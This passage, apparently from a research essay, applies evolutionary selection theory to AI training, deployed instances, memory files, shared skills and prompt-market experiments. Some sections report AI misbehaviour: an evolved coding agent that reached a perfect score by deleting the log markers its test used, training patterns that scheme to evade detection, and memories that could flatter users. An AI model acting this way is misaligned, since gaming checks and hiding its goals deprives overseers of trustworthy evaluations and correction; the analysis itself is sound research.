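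If the operator wipes all notes at restart, every successor of a busy instance loses the habit, so Δz is −1 for the busy half. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 3 × (−1)/2 = −0.75. The selection term is still 0.25, so the total change is −0.5 and the share of instances with the habit falls to zero.

| Where the trait is | Selection | Transmission | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
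| In the weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In notes that successors inherit | +0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| In notes that the operator wipes | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

In practice, a successor might receive a shortened version of the notes. If the habit survives the shortening two times in three, 1,000 of the 2,000 successors have it and the share stays at 0.5. Selection favours the habit as strongly as before, but the losses in copying cancel the gain.

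The equation is an identity, so it holds whether the habit attracted the work or the busy instances happened to be on a server that received more requests. The first generation looks the same in both cases. If the habit is the cause and everything else stays the same, its share keeps rising, to 0.9 and then to about 0.96. If the server was the cause and requests are later spread at random, the share has no tendency to rise beyond 0.75. Only a habit that attracts work produces differential replication in the full sense.

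An operator can repress competition here by giving every instance two successors regardless of what it did. Then w no longer varies, the covariance is zero and the habit stays at 0.5. This stops useful habits from spreading as well as harmful ones. In a chapter on plants and multilevel selection, Clarke argues that competition among parts can benefit the whole under some conditions, so differences among the parts need not cause a conflict that needs suppressing. An operator who wants better notes may have good reason to let instances compete.

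### Relatedness among copies

Frank's relatedness, r, measures how well a member's trait predicts the average of its group, the member included. Imagine many teams of instances, where each team runs on one model and different teams run on different models. For any trait that the weights fix, a member has exactly the value of its team's average, so r = 1. (If every team ran on the same model, the trait would not vary anywhere and r would have no value, since there would be nothing to predict.)

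For a trait in the notes, r can be anything from nearly zero to one. In a team of ten whose notes are unrelated, r is 1/10, the same as for ten unrelated animals. If all ten read the same notes, r is 1. If each member's notes have a similarity of 1/2 to those of the other nine, r = 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/2 = 0.55. The same ten instances can therefore have an r of 1 for one trait and 1/10 for another. The operators of Shulman's superorganism delete duplicates early, which keeps r close to 1 for every trait that matters to them.

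In Frank's model, policing cannot evolve for traits with relatedness r = 1. It evolves only when r < 1 − c, where c is the fitness an individual loses by policing, so c would have to be negative. Perfect copies already restrain themselves, which leaves no competition to repress.

AI instances may not restrain themselves in the same way, because the argument assumes that selection set the level of competition. Training and instructions could set it instead, and then identical copies may compete hard. Suppose a company uses two instances of one model to negotiate a contract, one for the buyer and one for the seller. They have the same weights, and each has instructions to get the better price. If successors inherit these instructions, siding with the buyer is a heritable trait, and its relatedness is zero. This is because every pair has one buyer's agent and one seller's agent, so the pair's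 average is the same whichever side a member is on. If sides were chosen at random, r would be 1/2, so the company lowers r by always pairing opposites.

Liver cells and nerve cells in an animal also have the same genes and different tasks, but they do not negotiate with each other. Selection has acted on animal genomes for their effects in all these cells at once, because the genes are passed on only if the whole animal reproduces. Two AI instances that negotiate against each other may not share an outcome in this way.

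*The Pando Problem* gives a reason to expect less real conflict than the instructions suggest. A person who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make them fence will find it hard to stage a genuine fight, because the person knows what both hands will do. The comparison is weaker for two instances with separate conversations, since neither has access to what the other is processing. The essay's second argument does not need such access. An instance that expects a similar system to act in a certain way may take this as evidence about how it will act itself, so the two could coordinate by prediction, without communicating. This coordination could serve the buyer, the seller or neither, and relatedness in Frank's sense does not affect which.

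If something other than selection holds competition at a fixed level, the condition for policing is rz > c(1 − z), which is easiest to meet when r = 1. Teams running on a model that tends to police could then do better than other teams, and that model could spread. So r = 1 rules out policing only where selection has already removed the competition. Where competition is fixed, policing can give one model an advantage over another, but it gives no instance an advantage over a teammate with the same weights.

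### The instance as the individual

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents the most developed evolutionary model of AI populations. The individual in this model is the instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so population size measures computing power, not the number of models in use. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances that its earnings finance in the next cycle.

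In Lo and Zhao's model, instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, such as a family of models from one developer. In each generation, every instance independently either helps humans, which reduces its own replication, or uses all its resources to replicate. The policy is the probability of helping, which is the same for the whole lineage. Lo and Zhao use this model to find when selection favours helping, a result that bears on the question of outside designers.

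One objection is that if all instances of a model have the same policy, they do not vary in anything heritable, so by Lewontin's conditions no selection can occur among them. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, claims more generally that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". Many AI models are single systems that cannot vary by themselves, and models trained on the same data towards the same goal tend to converge.

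The objection is correct about instances within a lineage, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose 500 instances each have a 0.5 probability of being busy, and busy instances again leave three successors while idle ones leave one. The busy half produces three quarters of the next generation, but the successors inherit only the probability, so half of them are busy too. Selection adds 0.25 to the share of busy instances and transmission removes 0.25, so the share stays at 0.5.

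If we add a second lineage of 500 instances, each with a 0.8 probability of being busy, the first lineage grows to 1,000 and the second to 1,300, or about 57 percent of the population. Selection has occurred between the lineages. Lo and Zhao's equations are consistent with this because they compare the growth rates of lineages. Lo and Zhao count instances as Harper counted ramets, to measure how large each lineage has become. This is reasonable, but calling the instance "the individual" suggests that instances of one model compete with each other, which is not part of their equations.

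Lo and Zhao's choice of unit affects the model's predictions because the model assumes that instances of a lineage act independently. For example, there might be two kinds of work, each favoured in half of all generations, with only instances doing the favoured kind leaving successors, three each. A lineage that divides its instances equally between the two grows by half in every generation. If all its instances always do the same work, it either triples or dies out. Lo and Zhao analyse the case where instances all act alike in an appendix and find that a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour then no longer has an advantage. They regard independence as most natural for separately deployed copies. But copies with the same weights may respond alike to the same situation, and there is a stronger case for treating a group that always acts together as one individual than for treating each of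 its members as one.

Kruijssen's own solution adds the missing variation artificially, by repeatedly making small random changes to the coefficients of a population of models, the numbers that training has set. Each change makes a model worse on average, but after an unpredictable change in the environment, one of the altered models is likely to suit the new conditions. In tests on simple simulated prediction problems, the altered population contained the best model after about 80 percent of these environmental changes. The system then gives more weight to recently accurate models. A successful model thus gains influence over a joint prediction, which is different from leaving more copies.

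Kruijssen's general claim is too strong for AI as a whole, because models from different developers differ, as do fine-tuned derivatives of the same model, and these differences are inherited when people copy the weights. Instances with the same weights can have heritable differences only through something like notes. Instances that differ in this way could be individuals in Lewontin's full sense, but Lo and Zhao's model would have to be changed to fit them, because members of one lineage would no longer share a single heritable policy.

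## Whether training is selection, and what competes in it

Lineages of AI models differ mostly because of training, which people often describe as a kind of evolution. If training is selection in the biological sense, it must involve individuals that meet Lewontin's three conditions. Those individuals would compete, and someone could try to repress that competition. Some training methods do involve such competitors, but the most common method adjusts a single model.

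### One set of weights or many

That method is gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm calculates a slope, which is how much the model's score would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the calculation. (The name comes from the habit of measuring error instead of score, so that improvement is a way down.)

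A model with a single weight, θ, and a score of −(θ − 3)² does best when θ is 3. If θ starts at 1, the slope is 4, and a step of one tenth of the slope takes θ to 1.4. The slope there is 3.2, so the next step takes θ to 1.72. Real models have vastly more weights, but the procedure is the same. There is only one current version of the model at any time, so no version leaves more copies than another.

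Evolution strategies are closer to breeding. The algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of a set of weights, scores each one and moves the original towards the best. Engineers use such methods when they can test a model but cannot calculate gradients. The copies differ in success, but they have no descendants, because the next batch comes from the updated original. Natural selection also tends to use up the variation it acts on (Frank 2025, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*), whereas CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy, is designed to maintain it.

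In population-based training, several models learn separately by gradient descent, and the algorithm periodically copies a stronger model over a weaker one. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, since the models differ, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies inherit their weights. In a population of ten, each extra copy of one model replaces another model.

An operator could repress competition in population-based training by letting every model keep its place regardless of its score. But equal success would not give the models a common interest, because they share no resource and produce nothing together. Population-based training therefore satisfies the first two assumptions of the biological model, differential replication and heredity, but not the third, that members depend on the success of a group.

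The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same principle to code. Its AI agents modify their own programs, and the system tests the modified agents and keeps the successful ones for later generations. Lo and Zhao (2026) describe in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* a descendant that reached a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test used to detect invented tool use. Giving every variant equal success would have removed this one's advantage, but also the advantage of every real improvement.

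### What the Price equation shows about learning

Frank's 2025 paper argues that gradient descent and natural selection have the same mathematical form. It writes one step of either as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the weights of a model or the average traits of a population. The force, f, is the slope of performance. The metric, M, determines how far θ moves for a given slope. The bias, b, covers other directed changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

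Frank derives this from the Price equation, whose selection term equals the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on that trait. M is therefore the variance in a population, whereas in gradient descent it is the step size an engineer chose.

Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0.8 and a relative fitness of 0.9, while the other half has a trait value of 1.2 and a relative fitness of 1.1. The trait variance is 0.04 and the slope of fitness against the trait is 0.5, so the average trait value should rise by their product, 0.02. Counting directly gives the same result, because the second half grows to 55 percent of the population, which raises the average from 1.00 to 1.02. A single weight that starts at 1.00, with the same slope and a step size of 0.04, also moves to 1.02.

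The two processes produced steps of the same size in different ways. The population's average changed because its members' shares changed, while each member kept the same value. Gradient descent changed the value of a single weight directly. If both processes continue without mutation in the population, its average can never pass 1.2, because no member has a higher value, but the weight can keep rising as long as the slope is positive.

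Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis", and does not claim that the equation reveals a hidden population inside gradient descent. The paper also shows that M, f and the other terms are enough to calculate a step, so knowing the frequencies of different variants adds nothing. The equation therefore applies with or without a population of variants, and cannot be used to tell which is the case.

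One of the paper's examples is the look-ahead optimizer, which trains a single set of weights for several fast steps, then moves a saved set part of the way towards the result. Frank likens the fast steps to selection within groups and the slow update to selection between them. The comparison may help someone design a better optimizer, but the algorithm has no groups and no members to compete with one another. There is therefore no competition to repress, even though the equations have the same form as those for selection.

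### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Some training methods make a model's outputs compete, at least mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and the weights are adjusted so that responses with high rewards become more likely. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the adjustment depends on how each response's reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

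The algorithm takes a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and has the model answer it several times. It then calculates an advantage for each response. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, this is

A = (R − μ)/σ

where R is the reward of the response, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, groups of four give the following results.

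| Rewards | μ | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one response can gain only if others lose. The first response is equally correct in the first two rows, but its advantage falls from 1 to 0.58 because the second response has improved. A response's advantage resembles a member's share, z/z̄, in Frank's model, which also depends on the rest of the group.

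If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations either set the result to zero or add a small number to σ. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a complete loss of the learning signal, whether all answers are right or all wrong. *ExTra* (2026) adds that a separate penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, if the developer uses one, can still change the weights. The signal is strongest when half of the responses succeed, according to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026).

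Engineers treat equal rewards within a group as a fault to work around. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method that replaces such groups with new samples and another that builds a substitute signal from the model's uncertainty at each word or part of a word. Standard GRPO therefore loses its signal when rewards are equal, but not all reinforcement learning does.

Equalizing success within a group stops improvement under standard GRPO, but not in biology. Under fair meiosis, some mice still raise more pups than others, and selection can act on that difference. Standard GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so four correct answers to one problem gain nothing over four wrong answers to another. If every response in a group does equally well, there is no difference to learn from.

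The responses also don't replicate in the ordinary sense. One set of weights produces all four, and none of them produces another. One could treat kinds of response as variants and the probability of each kind as its frequency, and successful kinds would then become more common. But this is a population of possible behaviours of one model, and a developer who equalized their success would stop the model from learning.

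Comparing whole teams restores the missing level. To train AI agents that work together, *DecArena* (2026) has the current model generate eight complete team attempts at the same task and gives each attempt a single reward. The update makes all the actions in the better attempts more likely. Suppose four teams of three make one attempt each and receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each member of a winning team then has an advantage of +1 and each member of a losing team has −1, so no member can gain by outdoing a teammate. Of the training methods discussed here, this is the closest to fair meiosis.

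When a team shares one reward, a member that did nothing in a winning team gets the same +1 as those that did the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that one version of GRPO with a shared team reward does not directly address this free-riding. Idleness still has a lower advantage on average if it makes the team less likely to win. But when teammates' actions also affect the result, that difference may take many attempts to show.

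*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to give each agent a signal that reflects its own marginal contribution to the team's reward. This makes success unequal again, so it is an alternative to repressing competition. If the measure is accurate, an agent gains by adding to the joint result rather than by taking credit from a teammate. Developers can estimate an agent's contribution by rerunning the task and changing what that agent does, whereas worker bees that eat eggs have no such measure.

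### Selection of systems and selection of patterns

Developers also choose among architectures, datasets and training procedures, and they keep what works. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) accepts that this is selection but argues that it differs from the natural selection that shaped animals, which acts on whole organisms. Every ancestor of every living thing stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is a precondition for every other trait. In AI development, selection acts on parameters and procedures based on how well they perform a task, not on whether an individual system survives.

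Drexler compares the result to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. Failure also has different consequences in evolution and in training. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, whereas even a poor intermediate state of a model's weights provides information about how to adjust them. On this view, competent AI systems need not have any drive to persist. In one of the essay's examples, a system learns to win a game without learning to want to play. Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they had such a drive to persist, for example by imitating the people whose writing they learned from, but regards this as a product of particular conditions that developers can change.

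Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply selection to cognitive patterns rather than whole systems. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences what it does, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit. Their selection model predicts that patterns gain influence to the extent that the behaviour they produce causes them to be selected.

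The main example is an AI that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. A pattern aimed at writing correct code does well, but it loses points wherever a test is wrong. A pattern aimed at reward itself passes the faulty tests too. So does a pattern with a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, if it pursues reward as a way to keep its influence until after training. A patchwork of narrow habits could also earn the maximum reward if they cover every situation in training.

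The two views conflict over the paperclip pattern. As Drexler says, nobody has put persistence into the training objective, yet a pattern that acts to preserve itself can score as well as any other. Such a pattern could therefore survive training, but training would not necessarily produce one. All the best-scoring patterns behave alike in training, so which one emerges depends on factors other than reward.

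Mallen and Shlegeris list several such influences. Scheming is more likely if each of the many possible long-term goals is a separate chance for it to arise. But reasoning about a distant goal takes time, and training may favour quick habits that skip it. Current models also stay close to what they learned from text before reinforcement learning began, and many never try the forms of cheating that would raise their reward. Drexler's claim about what emerges "by default" is in effect about these same influences. The dispute is therefore only partly about selection, and neither side has evidence that settles the rest.

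There is little competition among cognitive patterns for an equalizer to repress, although they can gain influence at one another's expense because the probabilities of a model's possible actions add up to one. Copying a finished weights file copies every pattern in it exactly once. During training, each small step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that should raise the reward of the whole model. To a first approximation, a pattern therefore cannot spread while lowering that reward, unlike a driving chromosome, which can spread while reducing the size of a litter.

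An exception arises when developers test a model and decide whether to keep it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A pattern that seeks reward leads the model to accept, and the developers then try to remove the pattern. A pattern that seeks influence after training leads the model to refuse, which forfeits the reward but avoids detection. Refusing benefits this pattern because the developers' decision is a second round of selection with a different criterion. The conflict is between the pattern and the developers, so repressing competition among patterns would not resolve it. Repression could only produce a model whose parts work together for whatever the reward measures, even where the reward is mistaken.

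A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes that the original leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that ideas passed between AI systems will become important, much as culture explains many human motives that selection on our ancestors does not. If so, even a complete account of training would leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained.

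### Inheritance through output

A new model can inherit from an older one without copying its weights. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and in distillation that text can come from a competitor's model. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) uses the mathematics of population genetics to work out what happens when this continues for many generations.

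In Gilestro's simplest case, knowledge is a list of items, each with a probability. The parent produces a sample of n items, and the child takes the frequencies in that sample as its own probabilities. If a rare item is missing from the sample by chance, the child and all its descendants lack it. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard description of genetic drift, which is change in a population through chance alone. Diversity, measured as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With n = 200, about 61 percent of it remains after 100 generations.

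Trained networks lose more variety than this formula predicts in some cases and less in others, but they do lose it. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's drawings. By the fifteenth generation, the generator drew only one blurred shape. Adding about 10 percent real digits in each generation preserved all thirty kinds.

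Each model has one successor whatever it does, so none of this is selection among models. The selection term of the Price equation is zero, and the whole change comes from imperfect transmission. The second assumption of Frank's model holds because the models inherit traits, but the first fails. Equalizing the models' success would have no effect because it is already equal.

Another experiment by Gilestro shows what selection adds. Three lineages of a small language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations, and each passed its additional weights to its successor. No lineage died out or multiplied. In one version the lineages never merged their weights, and their final accuracy was 0.796. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after every generation. Accuracy rose faster at first but ended at 0.804, close to the 0.80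 of a single model that learned everything.

This is a weak test of selection in general, because every lineage was going to learn all six skills anyway, leaving little variation for selection to act on by the end. But it shows how easily an operator can switch differential replication on or off while leaving inheritance unchanged. In animals the two occur together, because traits are passed on through reproduction.

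Traits can also pass through output that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues published work in which they instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and then had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats as well. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in several of OpenAI's models. They and others also demonstrated it in smaller open models.

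A developer who finds no trace of a trait in the training data therefore cannot conclude that the next model will not inherit it. It is unclear how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, whether such a trait is heritable depends on how the developer trains the successor. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the explanation is hard to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

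### Speeds of adaptation

The sixth assumption of Frank's model is that behaviour changes through selection over generations. Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts with selection alone and with selection aided by something else. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which leads to offspring in a given generation. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action matches the probability that the action leads to offspring. The environment then changes, and the best share for the first action rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way.

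Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed and the population adapts only as the rare, well-adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage first tries one or more variants of its behaviour, keeps the best and then learns as before. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half.

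Lo and Zhao measure how long each population takes to eliminate 99 percent of the growth it loses through poor adaptation. The Darwinian population needs about 145 generations and the Lamarckian one about 22. Agent-directed evolution needs only 6.2, even if the lineage tries just one variant per generation. The Lamarckian figure follows from the gap shrinking by 10 percent each generation. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size, which takes about 22 generations. Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out very rare and has a growth advantage of only about 8 percent per generation.

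The ranking depends on how well the population learns. If learning closes only a hundredth of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. The figures are therefore not estimates for real AI systems. More generally, selection weakens as learning succeeds, because lineages that behave alike grow at the same rate.

This undermines the use of Frank's resting point, z* = 1 − r, for AI systems that people train. In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1, so selection would eventually raise competitiveness, z, to 0.9. A developer may be able to train the members to a level of 0.3 in one cycle, long before selection has any effect. Brandvain and Wade's condition for policing at a fixed level of competition, rz > c(1 − z), then applies. If policing reduces a member's fitness by a tenth, c is also 0.1, and policing spreads only if z is above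 0.5, so it would spread at 0.9 but not at 0.3. Training that makes agents less competitive can thus remove the conditions under which they would evolve to police one another, leaving the group without policing if the training later fails.

Selection still matters where training has the wrong target. Lo and Zhao suppose that an evaluator rewards a behaviour other than the best one. The learning lineage settles on that behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection can correct the population because it depends on actual success, not the evaluator's score, but the correction is slow if the error is small. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the well-adapted lineage's eventual growth advantage would be about 0.5 percent per generation, a sixteenth of its initial value.

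The correction also requires selection to have a sound criterion of its own. In one of Gilestro's simulations, the operator scored 60 agents on how far they agreed with one another, and selection led them to a confident but wrong consensus. There must also be a lineage that has kept the right behaviour for selection to favour, and there may be none left if developers train every lineage against the same flawed evaluator.

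## Selection among deployed instances

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so selection among its instances would need some other heritable difference. Text that later instances read can provide one, but an instance's behavior rarely affects how many successors it has.

### How instances start and stop

Demand sets the number of instances. *Taming the Chaos* (2025), a paper on matching computing capacity to traffic, describes a chatbot service whose traffic is low late at night and rises sharply in the morning. The operator's software adds copies of the model when traffic rises and shuts some down when it falls.

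Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published a year of records from a company that runs AI models for its customers. They cover 6.1 billion requests, 9,174 models and 875,921 serving instances. A serving instance is a copy of a model loaded onto hardware, where it can handle many users' conversations. For one popular model, the number of requests stayed about the same over two months, but the number of serving instances fell along with the total number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

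The company's software sends each request to one of the least busy serving instances. Among those, it picks the one most likely to have already processed the same opening text, which saves work. A serving instance can therefore receive more requests because it recently handled the same user, but the quality of its answers has no effect. Spreading requests evenly equalizes workloads, but it does not repress competition, because a busy serving instance leaves no more descendants than an idle one.

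Agents that carry out longer tasks start in a similar way. Anthropic's developer guide *Start a session* defines a session as "an agent instance within an environment". The developer's program starts a session from a saved agent, which the company's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes as a combination of a model, instructions, tools and other components. A new session uses the latest version of the agent unless the developer chooses an older one.

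Developers can also give a single session a different model or different instructions without changing the saved agent or any other session. Like a mutation in a liver cell, the change may affect how well that session does its job, but no later session inherits it. They can also cap a session's spending, for example at $1.25, and a session that reaches the cap pauses. A wasteful session may therefore pause sooner than an efficient one, but the service does not replace it with a copy of the efficient one.

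### What later instances inherit

A developer who finds a better set of instructions can save it as a new version of the agent, and later sessions will start from it. If the developer runs two versions side by side and gradually moves work to the better one, the versions replicate at different rates and pass on their differences. The competitors are then versions of a configuration, and the developer decides how many sessions each one gets. Anthropic's guide mentions introducing new versions gradually, but gives no figures on how often developers choose between versions this way.

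Memory files offer another route. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes files that agents write in one session and read in later ones. Several agents can share a set of files, and a log records which session each entry came from so that developers can undo changes. Anthropic says the Japanese company Rakuten reduced its agents' first-pass errors by 97 percent with this feature.

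The Rakuten figure suggests that memories can affect what later sessions do, which is evidence of heredity but not that some memories spread more than others. Files kept separately for each user could differ, but the number of sessions that read a file depends on how often its user returns. A memory could reach more sessions by making its user return more often, for example by recording that the user enjoys flattery. Anthropic's announcement has no data on whether this happens.

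### How skills spread

The best evidence of unequal spread concerns skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an agent can load when a task requires it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and developers share skills mainly by copying the folders from one project to another.

Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used 2.19 million dated adoptions to reconstruct this copying on the code-sharing site GitHub. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 projects over 12 generations of copies. Most adoptions led to no further copies, and almost all copying came from a few projects. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, found that downloads were also very uneven on one marketplace, where 89 percent of the 89,280 skills had fewer than 86 downloads and a handful had between 10,000 and a million.

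Skills also vary, though half of the skill files on GitHub are exact copies of another file. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that only 14.6 percent of 137,470 skills from a marketplace were exact duplicates, while 66.8 percent closely resembled at least one other skill. They caution that resemblance does not prove descent, since two developers can write similar instructions independently. According to Seddik, only 20.9 percent of copies follow a later edit of their source. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, found that most edits add to a skill or refine it in small steps.

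Unequal spread is selection only if it results from differences between the skills, and some of it probably does. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) reports that web-search skills averaged 1,268 installations, compared with 42 for skills that manage local files. A few very popular skills could account for much of that gap, but a skill's purpose evidently matters. Seddik also finds that skills with risky features, such as instructions to take dangerous actions, reach fewer projects than chance would predict.

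Much of the rest may have little to do with the individual skill. Developers copy whole catalogues of skills far more often than single skills, and they prefer catalogues that others have already copied. A poor skill in a popular catalogue can therefore spread as far as a good one. Skills do not always help. When Chen and colleagues tested eight models, loading a skill lowered performance on 15 percent of tasks.

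When a whole catalogue is copied, each skill in it gains one copy, so none can gain at another's expense, much as in fair meiosis. If developers chose catalogues by how well they worked, selection would favour skills that improve the whole catalogue. Seddik's model of the choice includes a catalogue's size, age and popularity, but not how well its skills work. Catalogues may therefore meet the biological model's requirement that members of a group succeed equally, but not its requirement that useful groups do better.

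Selection may also be weak because the marketplace has no fixed number of places for skills. Zhu and colleagues found that, in families of skills with the same name, two thirds of the skills have a more complete relative, judged by length, code and written instructions. The less complete versions are still listed. They may be losing users, but a count of listings does not measure this.

Some skills are copied more often than others, and each copy inherits the traits of the original. Using a skill well does not give an instance more descendants. A skill spreads when a person copies it, and that person may never have seen it used.

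### A market that selects prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population in which an agent's conduct did determine its number of descendants. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In every round, they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

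An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters set up two markets with different charges:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote cost one unit and wrong answers were free.

The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they chose one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and another 1,000 units. The experimenters ran each market ten times.

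These charges put most of the original agents at risk. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, but the original agents were right only 37 percent of the time. A new agent went bankrupt if it got its first three answers wrong. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the original agents used about 309. At that rate, an agent went bankrupt in its fifth round.

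No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so any improvement had to come from changes in which prompts were present, as the biological model assumes, rather than from learning by the agents.

The table shows averages over ten runs, including averages for a neutral condition without payments. A founding lineage is one of the original 20 agents and its descendants.

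| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Each market produced the trait it rewarded, but the token market also produced agents that were nearly always wrong, even though wrong answers gave them no advantage. The model calculates better when it writes out its steps, so prompts that saved tokens also reduced accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market told agents to double-check their calculations.

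### Equal prospects without competing groups

In the neutral condition, the experimenters removed two agents at random in each round and replaced each with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewrite of a randomly chosen agent's prompt. The experimenters thus gave every agent the same expected number of descendants whatever it did, so no agent could gain at another's expense.

Selection favoured no prompt over another, so the agents' equal prospects did not give them a common interest. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. If the rise was not due to chance, it must have come from the rewriting, perhaps because the model tended to add instructions about care and method.

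Fair meiosis leaves differences between mice for selection to act on, but the neutral condition had nothing equivalent. Its ten runs were like ten separate groups, and none replaced another. If the experimenters had repeatedly ended the least accurate run and restarted it with prompts from the most accurate one, selection between runs could have favoured accuracy while prospects within each run stayed equal.

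The neutral condition also helps separate selection from the effects of rewriting. Accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market and 29 in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone might explain up to half of the gain. It probably explains less, because the neutral condition replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. The token market replaced almost exactly as many agents as the neutral condition, yet its final accuracy was 57 points lower. In eight of the token market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

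Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection accounts for three of the four changes in the two markets. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which did not differ significantly from the rise in the neutral condition.

The experiment shows that prompts can satisfy the model's first two assumptions, differential replication and heredity. But the experimenters built in the rule that gave profitable agents descendants. A developer who drops failing prompts and copies successful ones does something similar, but can also look at the answers and reject a cheap agent that is usually wrong. The experimenters also tested only one language model on one kind of problem, after adjusting some settings in a pilot study.

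The agents also shared no group product. One agent's answer had no effect on another's payment, so they competed only for places in the population. The experiment therefore cannot show whether equal success would make AI agents work for their group.

### Cooperation in the donor game

An earlier experiment did include a shared benefit. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but an agent does best if others give and it does not. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else, so a selfish agent risked receiving less later.

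After each generation, the richer half of the group survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, cooperation increased in three of the five groups that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five that ran on GPT-4o.

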